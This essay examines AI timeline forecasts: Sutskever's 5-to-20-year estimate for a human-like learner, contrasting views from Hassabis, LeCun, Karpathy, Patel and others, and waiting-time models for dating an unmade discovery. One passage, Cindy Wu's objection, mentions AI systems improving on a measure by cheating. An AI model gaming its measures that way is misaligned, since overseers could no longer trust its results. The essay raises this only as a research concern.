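# Forecasting AI when progress depends on new ideas rather than more computing power

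## Sutskever's estimate and what it is an estimate of

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview published on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever when he expected an AI system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years. Counted from the interview's publication, that range runs from late 2030 to late 2045.

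Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and served as its chief scientist. He now heads Safe Superintelligence, a research company that had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview and had no product. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are called AI timelines, and many of the best-known ones are based on measurable quantities, such as the computing power companies use for training or models' test scores. Sutskever bases his estimate instead on his belief that nobody yet knows how to build the system he is forecasting and that building it will require a discovery. If he is right, forecasters could learn little about the date from a chart of computing power.

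Sutskever gave no probability for his range of 5 to 20 years or for either end of it, named no central value, and did not explain where the numbers came from. He might have meant that the date will almost certainly fall inside the range or only that it probably will, and the odds for any particular year depend heavily on which he meant.

### A mind that can learn any job

Discussions of this kind usually focus on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and Sutskever explained in the interview why he thinks that target misleads people. On his account, the term arose as a reaction to "narrow AI". A chess program could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so researchers began to talk about a system that could do everything. Later, language models were pre-trained, meaning they learned to predict text from an enormous body of data. More pre-training made a model better at almost everything at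 once, and people came to picture AGI as a finished mind that has every skill when it leaves the laboratory.

Sutskever thinks this picture goes too far, because a human being would fail the test. Any one person lacks most of the knowledge that the world's jobs require and learns what a particular job needs while doing it. He compared the system he has in mind to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little as yet and could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel said that OpenAI's founding documents describe an AI that can do every job, whereas Sutskever was describing one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

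Both men used the phrase "human-like learner" for such a system. Here, it means an AI that can learn any job as well as a person can and becomes superhuman as a result. This ability depends on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after it enters use and retains what it learns. Systems built with the standard recipe stop learning when training ends.

Patel sketched two ways that a system that learns only as well as a person could become superhuman. It might become as good as Sutskever at machine-learning research and then improve its own learning algorithm. Or companies might place copies of it in every kind of job and pool what the copies learn, which human workers cannot do with their brains. A single model would then have all the skills in the economy, even if nobody ever improved the algorithm. Sutskever did not choose between the two. He thought rapid economic growth was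 likely once such a system was in wide use, but said its speed was hard to predict. Later he said that literal copies of himself would bring diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently.

The range of 5 to 20 years is somewhat ambiguous. Patel asked about two events together, the arrival of the learner and its becoming superhuman, and Sutskever gave one range for both. The ambiguity hardly matters if the learner becomes superhuman within months of arriving, but it matters a good deal if that takes a decade of learning on the job. Neither of them proposed a test that would tell an outsider the learner had arrived.

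The milestone also differs from the ones that other forecasters put dates on. A company could build an AI that does most office work by training each skill into it separately, and the result might still be a poor learner. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay he published a week after the interview, pointed out that AI laboratories were doing something like this by paying a chain of suppliers for practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He could not see why people who expected powerful AI soon were also enthusiastic about this work, since a human-like learner would make it pointless by picking up Excel on the job. But the skills earn money now, and skill at programming might help researchers find the better learner. Even so, "AI that can do most jobs" and "AI that can learn any job" are separate milestones,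 and their dates could lie years apart.

### Why he expects a missing idea

Sutskever starts from the puzzle of why models do very well on hard tests, yet have an economic effect that lags far behind their scores and make mistakes that a competent person would not. His example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The fix introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, the next fix brings back the first. He offered two possible explanations, both involving reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Companies must also choose which tasks to train on, and they may be choosing ones that resemble published tests, which would raise scores without improving much else.

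Both habits would do less harm if models were good at generalizing, that is, at applying what they learn in one setting to another. Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that today's models are like the first student, only more so, because their makers gather every competition problem ever set and then generate more. He thinks the models' fundamental weakness is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

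Patel divided the weakness into two parts. The first is sample efficiency, or how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. The second is how the learner can be taught. A junior researcher can pick up a way of thinking when a senior one shows them code and talks through a problem, while models so far need someone to devise a scored exercise for each step.

One candidate for the missing piece, discussed at length, was the value function, but Sutskever did not settle on it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer and receives a score, which the training algorithm then applies to every step. A value function supplies an earlier signal. The value of a situation s is V(s) = E[R | s], the average final score R that the learner can expect after reaching s. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing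 can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game, because V falls at once. Likewise, a model that gives up on an approach to a proof after a thousand steps could learn right then that it should not have tried it.

Sutskever suspects that people have an unusually robust value function and that emotions form part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, senses immediately how well they are doing and is competent after about ten hours. But Sutskever then said that anything you can do with a value function, you can do without one, only more slowly. A better value function would therefore speed up training but would not by itself close the gap in generalization.

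Sutskever accepts that people learn tasks involving vision and movement quickly because evolution gave them a head start, which statisticians would call a good prior. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has eyes that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, and Sutskever suspects that he could recognize cars well enough to drive when he was five. But people also learn mathematics and programming robustly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning, period", meaning some general principle of learning that today's methods lack.

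That conclusion is plausible, but the argument does not prove it. Programming is new, but people do it using memory, language and abstraction, which are older and which evolution may have shaped in ways that happen to suit programming. A defender of Sutskever could reply that if an evolved head start helps with skills that did not exist when it evolved, it is more or less what we mean by a general principle of learning. Sutskever also takes the existence of people as proof that such learning is possible. He is right, but engineers could still take two years or two hundred to reproduce human learning.

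Sutskever divides the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when they knew that training a larger network on more data with more computing power would give a better model. Companies loved scaling because it made spending low-risk. But the supply of data for pre-training is finite, and although Sutskever thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, he does not believe it would transform everything. He expects present methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

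The last two words attracted attention, and three days later Sutskever clarified them on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling would keep delivering improvements but that something important would still be missing. This reads more like a restatement than the retreat The Decoder described, since he had already said in the interview that current systems would continue to improve without becoming what he was after. Either way, a model that learned an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary experience, and kept what it had learned, would be evidence against him if its makers had built it by scaling up existing methods. Rising test scores would not be, because he predicts them.

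Commercial success would not refute Sutskever either. Patel asked him whether "stalling out" meant that the other companies would earn no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever was unsure what a stall would look like, but guessed that the companies would become similar to one another. He thought they could still have stupendous revenue, though perhaps not much profit because of strong competition. Once one company finds the better method, he expects the others to learn from its product that a different approach is possible, but not how it works, and to start looking for it.

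He hedged in two places. Safe Superintelligence had planned to go straight for superintelligence without selling anything on the way, and Sutskever said that he might change the plan if timelines turned out to be long, "which they might". He said this about forty minutes before he gave his range, and it suggests that he is not confident in the near end. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case building a human-like learner could be harder than he hopes. If each neuron does a lot of computing, someone might discover the right principle and still lack the machines to run it, so the date would depend on hardware as well as on an idea.

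### A date for something nobody knows how to build

Critics of the interview objected that Sutskever told Patel the subject is difficult partly because it involves discussing systems that nobody knows how to build, then said a quarter of an hour later when one would exist. They asked what evidence could favour 5 to 20 years over a few months or a century if the method is unknown. A forecaster would normally list the obstacles and estimate how long each might take to overcome. Sutskever did neither. When Patel asked what would make machines learn as people do, he first described the human value function, which describes the ability more than a way to build it. When Patel asked again, he said that he had many opinions but that companies no longer discuss all their ideas freely, so outsiders have no reasoning to check.

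Some of Sutskever's own earlier remarks strengthen the objection. In a previous interview with Patel, while he was still chief scientist at OpenAI, he hesitated to put a number on when AGI would arrive. He said that optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and that he tempered his own expectations by thinking of self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything but were still far from reliable. Asked how OpenAI had arrived at a revenue projection, he said that such estimates need data and that without it the error bars would be about a hundredfold in each direction. A revenue figure and a date are different kinds of quantity, but his later range of 5 to 20 years spans only a factor of four, which is narrow for an estimate with no published data behind it.

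Sutskever's exceptional research record gives his estimate some weight. NVIDIA (2026) credits him with contributions to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and to AlphaGo, sequence-to-sequence learning, the GPT models and the research that led to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The list comes from a press release, and NVIDIA was investing in his company at the time, but the main items are not in dispute. Someone who has watched several ideas develop into working systems probably has some sense of how long that takes. He may also have private evidence. He told Patel that his company was testing ideas about generalization and had made good progress over the previous year, though he called the work an attempt and did not promise that the ideas would prove correct. By July 2026 he was saying that the company had research worthy of scaling up.

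These points deserve some weight, but they lend little support to the two numbers. The ideas Sutskever saw succeed are a biased sample, because researchers don't build careers on ideas that go nowhere for thirty years. Skill at making discoveries is also different from skill at predicting when a whole field will make one. And he has a stake in the answer, because investors fund his company to find the missing principle. That gives him reason to believe, even sincerely, that the principle is missing and that people will find it before investors give up. His testimony is therefore much better evidence about whether current methods lack something basic, the question he is best placed to judge, than about whether the gap will close in 2031 or 2044.

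### Timelines, training compute and the place of ideas

A full timeline gives the probability that a milestone has arrived by each date. If T is the unknown arrival date, the timeline is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t). F never falls as t increases, and it levels off below 1 if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never come. The median is the date when F reaches 0.5, and an 80% interval can run from the date when F reaches 0.1 to the date when it reaches 0.9. Two people can share a median but disagree strongly about the next three years, the period that matters for many practical purposes.

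Few public forecasts give the whole curve, but some give usable points on it. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil saw around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil also gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. His two numbers concern different milestones, so they don't belong on a single curve. But each gives the probability he assigns to an event by a certain date, which "5 to 20" does not.

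Two more terms come up in nearly every attempt to derive such a curve. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the usual kind of language model is to multiply the number of adjustable parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

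*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the necessary compute every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Forecasters call the larger figure *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a reference year.

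The measure works well for ideas that reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, but it has trouble with the kind of idea Sutskever is waiting for. A new method is worth a factor of eight if the old method would have needed eight times as much compute to reach the same result. If the old method could not reach that result at any scale, no such factor exists. Even an excellent record of past efficiency gains may therefore contain nothing that resembles the missing discovery.

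This is the difference between compute-bound and insight-bound progress. Progress is compute-bound when its pace depends mainly on how much computing power is available for training and experiments, and insight-bound when it depends on conceptual discoveries that nobody has made yet, so that more computing power alone does not bring the milestone. These are the ends of a range, and almost everyone's view falls somewhere between them. Sutskever himself says that research needs some computing power and that building the very best system takes a lot of it, though he also says that past breakthroughs started on few processors. In *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of remarks by leading researchers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts about half of the effort into scaling, and John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, says it is hard to know what the field needs. The collection also notes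 that some people already felt around the release of GPT-4 that something more was necessary, and that reasoning models and tool use came later. Those advances are hard to place on the range. Reasoning models, for example, began with a new idea, but companies then put a lot of computing power into them.

Forecasters who disagree about timelines often disagree about where on this range the remaining work lies, and most take one of four views. Sutskever and those who share his diagnosis think the milestone requires a conceptual discovery, so forecasting the milestone means forecasting when that discovery will be made. Forecasters who anchor on computing power estimate how much effective compute a sufficiently capable system would need and when somebody will be able to afford it. A third group extends benchmark trends, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, to the level that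 the milestone seems to require. A fourth expects AI systems to take over much of AI research before long, in which case they would supply any missing ideas, perhaps quickly.

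## Other researchers who expect a missing breakthrough, and the dates they give

Others share Sutskever's belief that current methods lack something essential, but they give very different dates. Demis Hassabis gives even odds of AGI by 2030. Andrej Karpathy said in 2025 that it was about a decade away, and Yann LeCun has said that human-level AI would take at least that long. Patel still thinks that today's models cannot learn properly, but he now expects superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030.

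The researchers' dates differ partly because they disagree about how many ideas are missing and how close existing methods come to supplying them. They also disagree about how fast the world would change after the discovery, so their forecasts can differ by years when one person dates the discovery and another dates its effects.

### How many ideas are missing

In July 2025 Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he saw about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with every cognitive ability that people have. He has said that reaching it may take one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. His candidates include continual learning, long-term planning and an internal model of how the physical world behaves.

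One or two discoveries of that size could plausibly arrive within five years. But Hassabis also often says that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, they expected the project to take about twenty years, and that the field is roughly on schedule. They made that guess seven years before the transformer, so they can't have based it on a count of the discoveries that remain.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks more abilities are missing. In March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told Fridman that machines would need to learn how the world works from video, remember far more than they do now, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. He expected that developing these abilities and making them work together would take at least a decade and probably much longer, partly because researchers would run into problems nobody had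 noticed yet. A year later he sounded more hopeful, saying that researchers might have such systems working on a small scale within three to five years, though they would still have to scale them up.

A longer list of discoveries doesn't necessarily mean a later date. Four discoveries that take four years each would take sixteen years if each depends on the one before, but only four if four groups can work at the same time. LeCun's list overlaps a good deal with Hassabis's, but LeCun's date is later, largely because he expects the parts to be hard to combine and new problems to turn up.

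Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran the AI side of Tesla's self-driving programme, expects AGI to take about a decade because of several problems with AI agents rather than one missing principle. In *AGI is still a decade away*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 17 October 2025, he said that these agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, weren't intelligent enough, were clumsy with computers and didn't retain what people told them. He called the problems "tractable, but they're still difficult". He based his estimate of a decade largely on intuition, after some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field. He had also learned at Tesla that a system that works 90% of the time is a long way from a product. Getting from 90% to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90%, and getting to 99.9% took as much again.

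In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Karpathy that people would be improving agents for a long time. But he thought that missing context and trouble with particular tasks, such as operating a computer, held agents back more than a lack of intelligence did, and that much of this could probably be solved quickly if someone put in the work. Neither man had a measurement to settle this. Karpathy judged by how long such work had taken before, while Mowshowitz judged by how hard the remaining work looked. Karpathy's method is probably safer, since people tend to underestimate unfinished work, but it would miss a change in how fast the work gets done.

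### How close existing methods come

Patel's June 2025 forecast depended more on how far today's methods are from one missing idea than on how many ideas are missing. Patel (2025) wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, and that this had lengthened his timeline. He had asked models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks.

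He was more bothered that the models didn't get better with use. A model might start to pick up his preferences halfway through a session, then lose them when the session ended. Written summaries helped only a little. His coding assistant would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a page of notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

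Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and on 2032 for one that could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The second milestone is close to Sutskever's human-like learner, but doesn't require the AI to be superhuman.

He saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into a language model. But he thought seven years was a long time, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier. He was also wary of assuming that a simple idea would be quick to put into practice. Two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds easy.

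His distribution was lopsided too, with the chance of AGI in any given year dropping sharply after 2030. Companies had been increasing the training compute of leading models more than fourfold a year, and he expected shortages of chips, power and money to end this by about 2030. He also expected researchers to have used up the easier improvements in method by then. If AGI had not arrived by 2030, he thought the world might look fairly normal well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

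Two people who replied to the essay agreed that the gap was real but disagreed about its size. One of them, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years, gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI systems became superhuman programmers, they would speed up research so much that an idea that seemed due in 2032 would arrive later in the year they reached that level.

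The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had a median of roughly 2032 for dramatic change. Patel had the same median for learning on the job, but for different reasons. Greenblatt thought models learned worse than people mainly because they were less reliable at judging their own work and needed more data to learn the same thing. Both were matters of degree and were improving. He expected AI systems to fully automate AI research before they matched the best human learners, because companies could make up for inefficient learning with more data, more computing power and specially built practice tasks.

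Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel that the difference between how people and models learn was an interesting puzzle but probably not an important one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*). He thinks what a model learns within a session already falls somewhere between short-term and long-term learning in people. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Amodei could be right about that date even if Sutskever is right about what models lack.

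Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that anyone knows how far today's models are from AGI. In July 2025 he debated the researcher Abram Demski in a written exchange, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski broadly accepted the picture in *AI 2027*, and Benson-Tilsen wanted to show that AGI within ten years was not extremely likely. He argued that people can create new concepts, and that nobody understands how they do it well enough to say how many ideas separate today's models from the same ability. He also argued that models' good performance on familiar tasks reveals little about how far they have to go, because they learned those tasks from people who had already done the hard thinking.

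Benson-Tilsen's argument counts against being nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2030. It gives much weaker support to a late date, because someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing can't rule out that only one is, or none. This suggests a wide distribution of possible dates, with a fair amount of probability on the next few years.

### What changed Patel's mind

For more than a year after his June 2025 essay, Patel kept returning to the same missing ability. In his December 2025 essay, he called himself "moderately bearish" in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. Patel (2026) repeated the saxophone comparison in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* on 7 August 2026, and said that AI systems couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if they could carry only written notes between sessions.

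By mid-October he was saying that systems matching people in every cognitive domain were "a couple years away", according to an interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). On 13 November, Patel (2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thought that AI systems would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected them to then make so much progress in a single year that superintelligence would follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

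Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, by his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to produce what he described as a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that they had solved the problem without those abilities.

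He then argued that AI research is an easier target for AI systems than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and often care about a particular problem only because it may lead to one. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which they can measure. AI systems might therefore make a lot of progress by being persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring subjects. Patel's example was the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, and many researchers had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. If most breakthroughs are like that, many of the missing ideas are close to existing ones, and AI systems could find them through persistent searching.

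Continual learning itself had not arrived. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said on 24 November that models were still held back by the learning abilities they lack, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He had used a video editor who learns the job over six months as the example for his 2032 milestone. So he still saw the same gap, but now expected AI systems to help close it. He thought they could make as much progress in one year as had been made in the six years or so between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The *AI 2027* author had told him essentially the same thing seventeen months earlier.

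Patel's date moved less than readers might infer from the headline. He had already given even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 and had written that this would lead, at least, to a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. Superintelligence "by 2030" is a stronger claim about a more demanding milestone, but the date is only two years earlier, and he gave no probability for it. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people often discuss timelines without saying whether they mean the arrival of a new capability, its effects on the physical world, or the point at which people can no longer change course.

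Patel's public evidence is strongest for problems that come with a clear test. He also cited METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, which had concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's help. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check how well the data support the figure. Doubling the pace on well-scoped tasks is also much less than making six years of general progress in one.

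Some of the claims Patel had heard had even less support. In the October interview, he described an Anthropic employee who expected AI systems to beat people at AI research within nine months and cited inside information, but refused to say what it was.

Cindy Wu raised a more basic objection on X, arguing that much of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can improve on without cheating. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how soon one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game measure partly answers Wu's objection, because it tests learning directly. But researchers can use a score to recognize a better learner without knowing where to look for one, and nobody knows whether the missing principle is close enough to current methods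 for a search guided by such scores to find it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects much of the same acceleration. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agreed that within a few years models would be superhuman at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of processors together. He wrote that this would make it much easier to experiment with new designs, but would not make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thought good ideas could become much more valuable than good execution, since execution would be easy. Patel expects AI systems to find the missing idea through these easier experiments, whereas on Lambert's view years of them may not produce one.

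### How fast the world would move afterwards

Patel's old and new forecasts both include a sudden rise. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned as the brain does, argues that a late discovery could be followed by very fast progress, although people often assume that a late date means gradual change. He made this argument in *Foom & Doom*, a two-part essay from June 2025. "Foom" is an old nickname for a jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in days, weeks or months.

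People invented farming, science and spacecraft without a more advanced species to copy, so Byrnes infers that the human cortex runs a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He doesn't expect language models to develop into such an algorithm. They became useful early because they learned from human writing, which let them reproduce many human skills while their own ability to learn was still limited.

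A system that had to work things out for itself would get no such head start. It might do nothing of commercial interest until almost all of its parts worked, and by then its makers would be most of the way to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligent one might take between zero and about 30 person-years of research. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months if the work divided evenly.

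Byrnes expects this kind of AI to need very little computing power by current standards, because a brain needs so little. Companies could train and copy it in the huge data centres they had already built for language models. Its abilities could therefore grow quickly even if it never improved its own design, though he thinks it might. He is unsure of the dates. The discovery could be a few years or a couple of decades away, and his argument doesn't tie the timing to a trend in spending or test scores.

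Greenblatt's reply to Patel supports part of this with an estimate that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computing in a lifetime, while companies would soon carry out training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as the best human learners and used about as much computing as a brain, companies would already have enough hardware to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. But Greenblatt cautioned that matching human sample efficiency might take far more computing for each thing learned, in which case the rise in ability would be slower. Sutskever's doubt about how much computing a neuron performs matters for the same reason.

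LeCun told Fridman that nobody would discover a secret and switch on a finished AGI, because each ability would arrive in weak form and improve over years. Karpathy also expects gradual change, with AGI blending into economic growth of about 2% a year, as earlier waves of automation did. In the LessWrong discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, one reply objected that past technologies raised growth when they increased the number of minds or the ideas each mind produced. AI would do both if it learned like a person and companies could copy it, so the comparison with ordinary automation seems weak. Still, Karpathy could be right for a decade or more if the first versions are expensive and unreliable.

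In 2025, Patel expected a huge jump in the value of AI once someone solved continual learning. But he also expected plenty of warning, because companies compete to release new features early and the public would see a broken version before a good one. If Byrnes is right, this warning might never come, because a half-finished version of the algorithm he expects would give companies nothing to sell.

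Patel's expectation fits the recent past better, because companies released language models and reasoning models while they were still weak. But those systems could learn from human writing, an advantage Byrnes thinks the next kind of AI will lack. People will probably see the breakthrough coming if it is an addition to language models, but if it is a separate learning algorithm, there could be few signs of it even when the discovery is close.

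## How to put a date on a breakthrough nobody has made

Forecasters can estimate how likely a discovery is to come within five years or within twenty, even though they can't predict its exact date. They usually do this with the mathematics of waiting times, which engineers also use for component failures and physicists for radioactive decay.

### One discovery at a constant rate

Suppose that progress waits on a single discovery, that many people are looking for it, and that nobody can tell who is close. The simplest model gives the discovery a constant hazard rate, written λ, which is the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. If T is the wait in years, the chance that the discovery has arrived after t years is

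P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

If a breakthrough has a constant rate λ of arriving per year, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is e^(−λt), the product of the chances of failure in each short stretch of time. The median wait is 0.69/λ, so a median of 10 years requires a λ of about 0.069, or a chance of just under 7% each year.

A median of 10 years is a convenient example because it is twice the low end of Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years and half the high end. With that median, there is an 80% chance that the discovery takes between 1.5 and 33 years, a 10% chance that it comes sooner, and a 10% chance that it comes later. The upper limit is about 22 times the lower one. A different λ would change both limits but not their ratio. These figures are a worked example, not anyone's published forecast.

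In this model, past failure has no effect on the remaining wait. After s years without success, the chance of waiting at least another t years is e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs), which equals e^(−λt), the same as at the start. If 2035 arrives with no discovery, the median moves to 2045, so someone who has been saying "ten years away" for a decade isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

That is true only while the forecaster is sure of λ. If the median really is 10 years, a search has a one in eight chance of failing for 30 years, and most people would start to doubt the rate before then. λ also rises over time if more researchers join the search or AI systems speed it up, which makes the distribution narrower for a given median.

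### Several discoveries in a row

Now suppose that the milestone needs k discoveries, that each depends on the one before, and that each has the same hazard rate λ. The total wait follows a gamma distribution:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The terms in the brackets cover the numbers of discoveries, from 0 to k − 1, that would leave the work unfinished at time t. The average wait is k/λ and its standard deviation is √k/λ, so the spread relative to the average is 1/√k. This falls as k grows because slow and fast discoveries partly cancel out.

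The table, calculated from the formula, shows the effect when the median for the whole sequence is 10 years. The last column gives the highest chance of a wait between 5 and 20 years across all values of λ.

| Discoveries in sequence | Relative spread | Central 80%, in years | Ratio of 90th to 10th percentile | Highest possible chance of 5 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.5 to 33 | 22 | 47% |
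| 2 | 71% | 3.2 to 23 | 7.3 | 65% |
| 3 | 58% | 4.1 to 20 | 4.8 | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 4.8 to 18 | 3.8 | 82% |

This means that someone who thinks four ideas are missing can give a narrower range of dates than someone who thinks only one is, provided they know how quickly ideas of that size arrive. Hassabis's estimate of "one or two" breakthroughs allows for a very early or very late date, while a list as long as LeCun's makes both less likely. As the search goes on without success, it becomes more likely that only the last step remains, so the expected wait gets shorter.

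The discoveries may not form a sequence. If any one of several ideas would be enough, their hazard rates add, which brings the date forward but leaves the ratio at 22. If the milestone needs four ideas and separate groups can look for all of them at once, the ratio is about 4.4, not much higher than for four ideas found in sequence. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, as Benson-Tilsen argues, the forecaster has to average over all these cases. The early end of the forecast range should then reflect the chance that only one idea is left, and the late end the chance that there are many.

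### What "5 to 20" would have to mean

Sutskever attached no probability to his range, so any probabilistic reading of it is an assumption. A natural one is that he meant an 80% interval. The upper end of his range is 4 times the lower end. For one unpredictable discovery, it should be about 22 times the lower end, so on this reading his range is far too narrow.

Reading the range more loosely helps only a little. If the rate of discovery is constant, a single discovery has at most a 47% chance of falling between 5 and 20 years from now, and that maximum requires a median of 7.5 years. Someone who believed this model could not say that the date would *probably* fall in the range. They could roughly describe the range as the middle half of the distribution, with a quarter of the probability on each side, because the model puts the upper end of that interval at 4.8 times the lower end, and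 20 years is 4 times 5.

Sutskever may have had good reasons for a narrower range. He might think several discoveries are needed, and the table shows that about four in a row would produce a range that narrow. But he spoke of a general principle of learning, which sounds more like a single discovery.

A delay after the discovery would fit his account better. Someone would have to develop the idea and train a large system that uses it, and that system would then have to learn until it was superhuman. Suppose this takes 4.3 years and the median wait for the discovery is 4.7 years. The chance of finishing everything is then 10% within 5 years and 90% within 20, which matches his range. A real delay would vary, but it would still narrow the range if it were more predictable than the discovery. The delay between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model was shorter, at two years, but OpenAI was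 adding to a system it already had.

A narrower range would also make sense if his company's ideas about generalization are working. The discovery would then be partly made, and he would be estimating how long it takes to finish, which is less uncertain. The near end of his range is easier to defend than the far end. He can rule out the next year or two if he knows that nothing is ready yet, but to rule out a wait of more than 20 years he needs a reason to think the search will succeed by then, and he has not given one in public. He may have been too confident, or he may have meant the range only as a rough guess.

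### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far treat λ as known, but for a discovery nobody has made, the only direct evidence about the rate is how long people have tried and failed. Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the daily chance was fixed but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first day. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

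For AI, each year of failure takes the place of a sunrise. After n years without the discovery, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance for the year after is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When you multiply m of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of no success in the next m years is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

AI became a research field at a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. Counting from then to 2025 gives 69 years of failure, so the chance of no success in the next 20 years is 70/90, and the chance of success is about 22%. Counting from 2012, when Sutskever's first age of research began, gives 13 years of failure and a 59% chance. If his age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, doesn't count as looking for a new idea, only eight years of failure remain, and the chance rises to 69%.

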